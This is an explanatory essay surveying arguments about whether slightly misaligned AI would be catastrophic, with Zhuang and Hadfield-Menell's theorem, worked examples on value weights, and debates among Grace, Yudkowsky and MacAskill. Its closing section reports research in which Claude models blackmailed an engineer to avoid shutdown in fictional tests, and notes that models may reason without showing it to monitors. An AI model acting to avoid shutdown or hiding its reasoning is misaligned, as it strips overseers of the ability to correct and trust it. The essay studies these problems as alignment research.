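*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models part of the claim mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world, but a robot's goal includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of every feature, and the robot always prefers more of those in its goal. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one feature means less of another.

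"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a robot's work settles into a final state, every feature missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in its goal, so it wouldn't have finished.

Their illustration is a system that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The system's value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The total rises at first, to 20 when all four are at 5, so anyone judging the system by its early results would think it was working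 well. The total then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement have reached 7.1 each and the other two are at zero.

A drop from 16 to 14 is not a disaster. The harm depends on how far the neglected features can fall and how much that lowers the person's welfare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot can eventually push welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. First, any sufficiently extreme change to the world must either be impossible or leave welfare below that level. Second, at least one neglected feature must be able to fall far enough. The result holds for any optimisation method because it depends only on the goal and the limits on resources.

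King Midas, whom Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use to introduce the problem, makes a simple example. Suppose he has 100 units of resources to divide between gold and food, and his welfare is the logarithm of his gold plus the logarithm of his food. With a logarithm, each doubling adds the same amount, so the last scraps of food matter enormously. A robot that knows only about gold keeps converting food into gold:

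| Gold | Food | Midas's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.6 |

His welfare falls without limit as the food runs out. But if something kept food from dropping below 10, he would end up exactly as well off as he started. A weaker party might likewise survive alongside a stronger one with an incomplete goal if something else guaranteed the weaker party a minimum of what it needed.

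Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is for the robot to leave everything outside its goal unchanged, so that any progress towards the goal is a real gain. They acknowledge that it would be hard for a robot to avoid affecting the many things nobody has told it about. The restriction can also make the robot useless. If it had to leave Midas's food at 90, it couldn't make him any more gold, because he has no other resources to make it from.

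The other remedy is for the person to keep changing the goal. This doesn't help in the worst case, because a wasteful robot could destroy most of the food for a speck of gold before anyone reacted. Midas would do best to switch such a robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot takes resources from other things only when it can use them for its goal. The person can then ask for whatever would benefit most from another unit of resources. At the start, another unit of gold adds about 1/10 to Midas's welfare and another unit of food only 1/90, so he should ask for gold. He should stop at 50 units of each. With more than two features, he could keep switching to whichever would add most to his welfare per unit. If the robot also left other things alone, regular updates would eventually lead to the best possible state.

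Updating works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and lets them change its goal. A superintelligence might well be too fast, and one that had taken over might not allow the changes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several works on limiting how hard a system pursues a flawed goal. That approach has the same weakness, because people need enough control to make the system stop at the second row of the table.

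The theorem also doesn't cover an AI whose goal includes everything people care about but in slightly wrong proportions. Whether such an AI is dangerous depends on how its values respond to more resources.

### Omissions, weights and diminishing returns

Suppose an AI has resources R to divide between its own ends and people. It gives people an amount y and keeps the rest. It puts a weight w on people's welfare and 1 − w on its own ends. If the value of each grows with the logarithm of the resources it gets, the AI maximises

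$$(1-w)\,\ln(R-y) + w\,\ln y$$

It does best when another unit would add as much on one side as on the other:

$$\frac{w}{y} = \frac{1-w}{R-y} \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = wR$$

People's share then equals their weight. If the AI controlled the Sun's whole output and gave people a weight of one billionth, they would get about twice the sunlight that now reaches Earth. That weight is also well above the one part in 60 billion that a patient AI with no rivals might lose by sparing people.

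Now suppose instead that value grows in direct proportion to resources. The AI maximises

$$(1-w)(R-y) + wy$$

If an AI places weight w on people's interests and 1 − w on its own goals, and its returns don't diminish, each unit of resources it gives to people adds w to its utility and gives up 1 − w. People therefore get nothing if w is below one half and everything if it is above. They would be far better off with the AI that gave them a weight of one billionth but had diminishing returns than with this one at a weight of 49%, which would leave them with nothing.

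There are many possibilities in between. If value grows with the square root of resources, the ratio of people's share to the AI's is the square of the ratio of their weights:

| How value grows with resources | People's share with a weight of one billionth | People's share with a weight of 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1 part in a billion | 49% |
| Square root | About 1 part in a billion billion | 48% |
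| Direct proportion | Nothing | Nothing |

One part in a billion billion of the Sun's output would power about four million human bodies. So a weight on human welfare that would be ample under one kind of diminishing returns could, under another, leave all but a tiny fraction of people dead.

If the AI's goal leaves people out, w is zero and they get nothing in any row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about this error. A weight that is too low is a different error, and it may do little harm if returns diminish quickly. A third error is giving the AI values whose returns don't diminish, in which case even a weight close to half won't help. "Slightly misaligned" could describe any of the three, which is one reason people can agree about how an AI's values differ from ours and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

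Yudkowsky and Soares draw a related distinction between an AI that has only some human values and one that has all of them, but at a low weight that starts to matter once its other wants are satisfied. The second AI might want a fixed amount for itself and leave people the rest, however little weight it gave human values. The first might care about people's comfort and health but not their freedom. It could spend a generous share of its resources on keeping them in comfortable captivity, where they would survive but not flourish.

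### Whether small errors stay small

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that human values span a range. People's values differ and would probably still differ after much reflection. The same person might reach different conclusions depending on what she read first. A future controlled by an AI whose values fell within this range would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by some other human. Grace adds that many people with bad values behave acceptably because the law and their neighbours give them reasons to. This extra margin for error is probably smaller for a very capable AI, which would have less to fear from either.

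The important question is how large an AI's alignment error would be compared with the error people could tolerate, so it isn't enough to show that nobody can align an AI perfectly. Grace points out that nobody knows how much error people could tolerate. That amount may depend on the threat. In Lo and Zhao's model, for example, the share of AI activity that has to be helpful depends on how much harm the rest does.

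Grace thinks the error in an AI's values might be small, because AI systems learn values from examples, much as people do, and more examples make the copy more accurate. She compares values to faces, which someone could call "fragile" because a face without a nose looks wrong. Programs that generate faces almost never forget the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. People make the same kind of mistake when they try to write down human values from memory and leave out boredom, and she guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009. She also asks what values could be close enough to ours for an AI to learn them in training but still lead to disaster. The AI might weigh satisfaction slightly too heavily against joy, but she doesn't see why that would be terrible. Or it might take our failure to change things as a sign that we like them as they are, and crush every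 attempt at improvement.

Her face example has a weakness. A program that generates faces is built to produce typical ones, whereas an AI that maximises something looks for whatever scores highest. If you search for the picture that a face-recognition program rates most highly as a face, the result can be a pattern no person would recognise as one. The program judges ordinary photographs well, but the search finds a kind of picture it never learned to judge. Similarly, an AI with a good copy of human values might make sensible choices in familiar situations and terrible ones when it could rearrange a galaxy.

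People's own values may diverge in the same way. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Today they might support the same charities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

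If small differences in values are so dangerous, the danger isn't specific to AI, and most of us should be nearly as worried about handing the future to a stranger as to a slightly misaligned machine. Grace treats this as a reason to doubt that small differences are so dangerous, and says that anyone who disagrees has a more general problem than AI. But people with different values have never had unlimited power, so the fact that neighbours with different moralities get along is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

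How hard an AI pursues its goals matters as much as how accurate its values are. Grace notes that no real system could be a perfect maximiser, since the calculations would be far too large. She can imagine an AI that makes Walmart very profitable by planning and forecasting as a good executive would, without considering whether to take over the world for Walmart. An AI might also care only about the near future. An AI that only wanted to win its current chess game would have no reason to spend time gathering resources. Companies that found strong maximisers hard to control would have a reason to build AIs that maximise less strongly, although competition could lead them to build stronger ones.

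Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein reply to Grace point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). They argue that existing work answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them. They also argue that current alignment techniques probably won't be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Respecting people without sharing their aims

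An AI could also be safe to live with if it left people alone for reasons unrelated to human values. For example, an AI that wanted only paperclips could do a job well and spend its wages on paperclips. Some optimists argue that this kind of alignment is enough if AIs can own property and make contracts, as Salib and Goldstein propose. The AIs would still need some inclination to compromise and avoid violence, but they wouldn't have to want what people want.

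In the example above, if people own an amount P and the AI won't take it, the AI has only R − P to divide. People keep P even if w is zero and the AI's values have no diminishing returns. An AI that respected people's property but didn't care about them at all could therefore be safer for them than one that gave them a weight of 49% but was willing to take what they own.

How safe people are depends on why the AI doesn't take their property. If it holds back only because cooperation benefits it, people are safe only while they have bargaining power. If it would refuse to steal even when nobody could stop it, people are much safer, but developers then have to get that refusal right. For example, an AI that refused to take people's land could still heat the planet, unless it also counted that as taking what was theirs.

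Developers may still find it easier to teach an AI to respect boundaries than to teach it everything that makes life worth living. People have practice at defining boundaries, since most of the law concerns what we may not do to each other rather than what makes a good life. An AI that respected boundaries might also tolerate human values that its developers had never thought of. For example, it wouldn't need to understand why people hate repetition if it let them decide how to spend their days.

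### Surviving and still losing most of what was possible

A future can also go badly wrong by some standards while everyone in it is happy. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how good the future is likely to be if humanity survives. They assign a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to a future better than 99.99% of those they think possible. They call a future mostly great if it is worth at least 0.5, which means it is at least as good as a coin toss between extinction and a future worth 1.

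MacAskill and Moorhouse then describe what they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that this world could still be missing most of what was possible, even though most people would be reluctant to risk it on a coin toss. If a larger population of happy people is better, a civilisation that stayed in one solar system would have left nearly all the available value unused. Its people might also own billions of conscious digital beings and treat them as ordinary software. Or they might be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only conscious experience mattered, the resources spent on friendship and achievement could have produced much more happiness in some other form.

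To show how one flaw could do so much damage, they suggest that the value of the future might be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity:

$$V = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_N$$

Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors will average about 0.5, but their product will average only 1/32, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures will be worth less than 0.034, and only one in a thousand will be worth more than 0.48. If four factors are perfect and the fifth is 0.05, their average is 0.81, but the future is worth 0.05.

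The formula is also relevant to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Grace. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, which fits Yudkowsky's claim about boredom. If all five are at 0.9, the future is worth 0.59, which supports Grace's view that small errors do limited damage. But with twenty factors at 0.9, it is worth only 0.12, so small errors could still destroy most of the value if human values have many parts and each is essential. If value were an average instead of a product, twenty factors at 0.9 would give 0.9, and losing one completely would lower the value by only a twentieth. Neither side has shown which formula is closer to the truth, or that any simple formula is close.

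MacAskill and Moorhouse also conclude that nearly all plausible moral views make a mostly great future hard to reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, then even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. People who held such a view would also have to choose a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

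This seems fanatical, which is one reason to think that value has an upper limit. But a limit doesn't make the target much easier to hit. On one such view, good and bad things count separately, and the common-sense utopia around a single star is already most of the way to the limit. An equal amount of badness would cancel most of the good in the whole universe, so a civilisation spread over 10²² stars would fail to be mostly great if it used one star's worth of resources for something terrible. MacAskill and Moorhouse find a few moral views that are easier to satisfy, but they think those views have serious problems.

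If they are right, then alignment would have to be very close to perfect, or people would have to steer very well afterwards, for the future to be nearly as good as possible. It doesn't follow that people need such precision to survive. An AI might give people the common-sense utopia and turn every other galaxy into paperclips. That could count as an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense, since humanity would have lost most of its potential, and Yudkowsky and Soares would call it a tragedy on a cosmic scale. But hardly anyone alive would be worse off than today, and most people would be far better off. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* similarly argues that a future one hundred-thousandth as good as the best possible one may sound barren, but our own world with all the suffering removed might be no better on that scale.

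The same standard applies to futures that people control. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument concerns a world in which nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome, whether or not AI has taken over. Their companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, points out that a small target isn't necessarily hard to hit if someone aims at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. So people who kept the freedom to change course might still reach a very good future after an imperfect start. They would lose that chance under an AI that kept them comfortable but took that freedom away.

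### How well alignment training carries over today

Experiments on existing AI systems can show what sort of errors training leaves behind and whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another, but they can't test what a superintelligence would do with a galaxy.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a failure that Anthropic found in its earlier Claude models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes did something plainly wrong to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down, such as blackmailing an engineer over an affair. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this data it reached about 1%.

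The team got the same improvement from a very different set of examples, 1/28 the size, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. A model trained this way also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, because misbehaviour stayed at 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why.

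In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through a later stage of training.

These results support Grace's view that AI systems can learn general values from examples. But the original failure looks more like a gap in what the model had learned than a small error spread evenly across all situations. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so the model had learned little about how to behave when using software tools on its own. It seems to have fallen back on what it had read about AIs in fiction. In one test, it behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model like this may have roughly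 the right values in one setting and seriously wrong ones in another, and an average across tests would hide the difference.

Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can also hide misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out situations in which even their best models would do serious harm, and they don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

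Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found another reason not to infer a model's values from its behaviour in training. They first trained two models on documents, with a different set of principles described to each, and then trained both on the same examples of good behaviour. Because of the earlier training, the models adopted different values in new situations.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic team's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of their first attempts generalized poorly. Lindsey adds that such problems are getting harder to see. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than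 earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more of what it is doing.

Known failures are becoming easier to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten common problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers. But each of these problems already had a test, so the list would not have included a missing value that nobody had thought to test for, such as boredom, Yudkowsky's example.

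Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he compares what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection with what a typical human would want, and says it is close but he would probably pick Claude. If he is right, at least one AI already falls within the range of values that Grace considers acceptable. He is still very worried about future systems. His comparison is also a personal judgement about a model that people could still retrain or switch off, while the near-perfect alignment claim is about an AI that nobody can correct.
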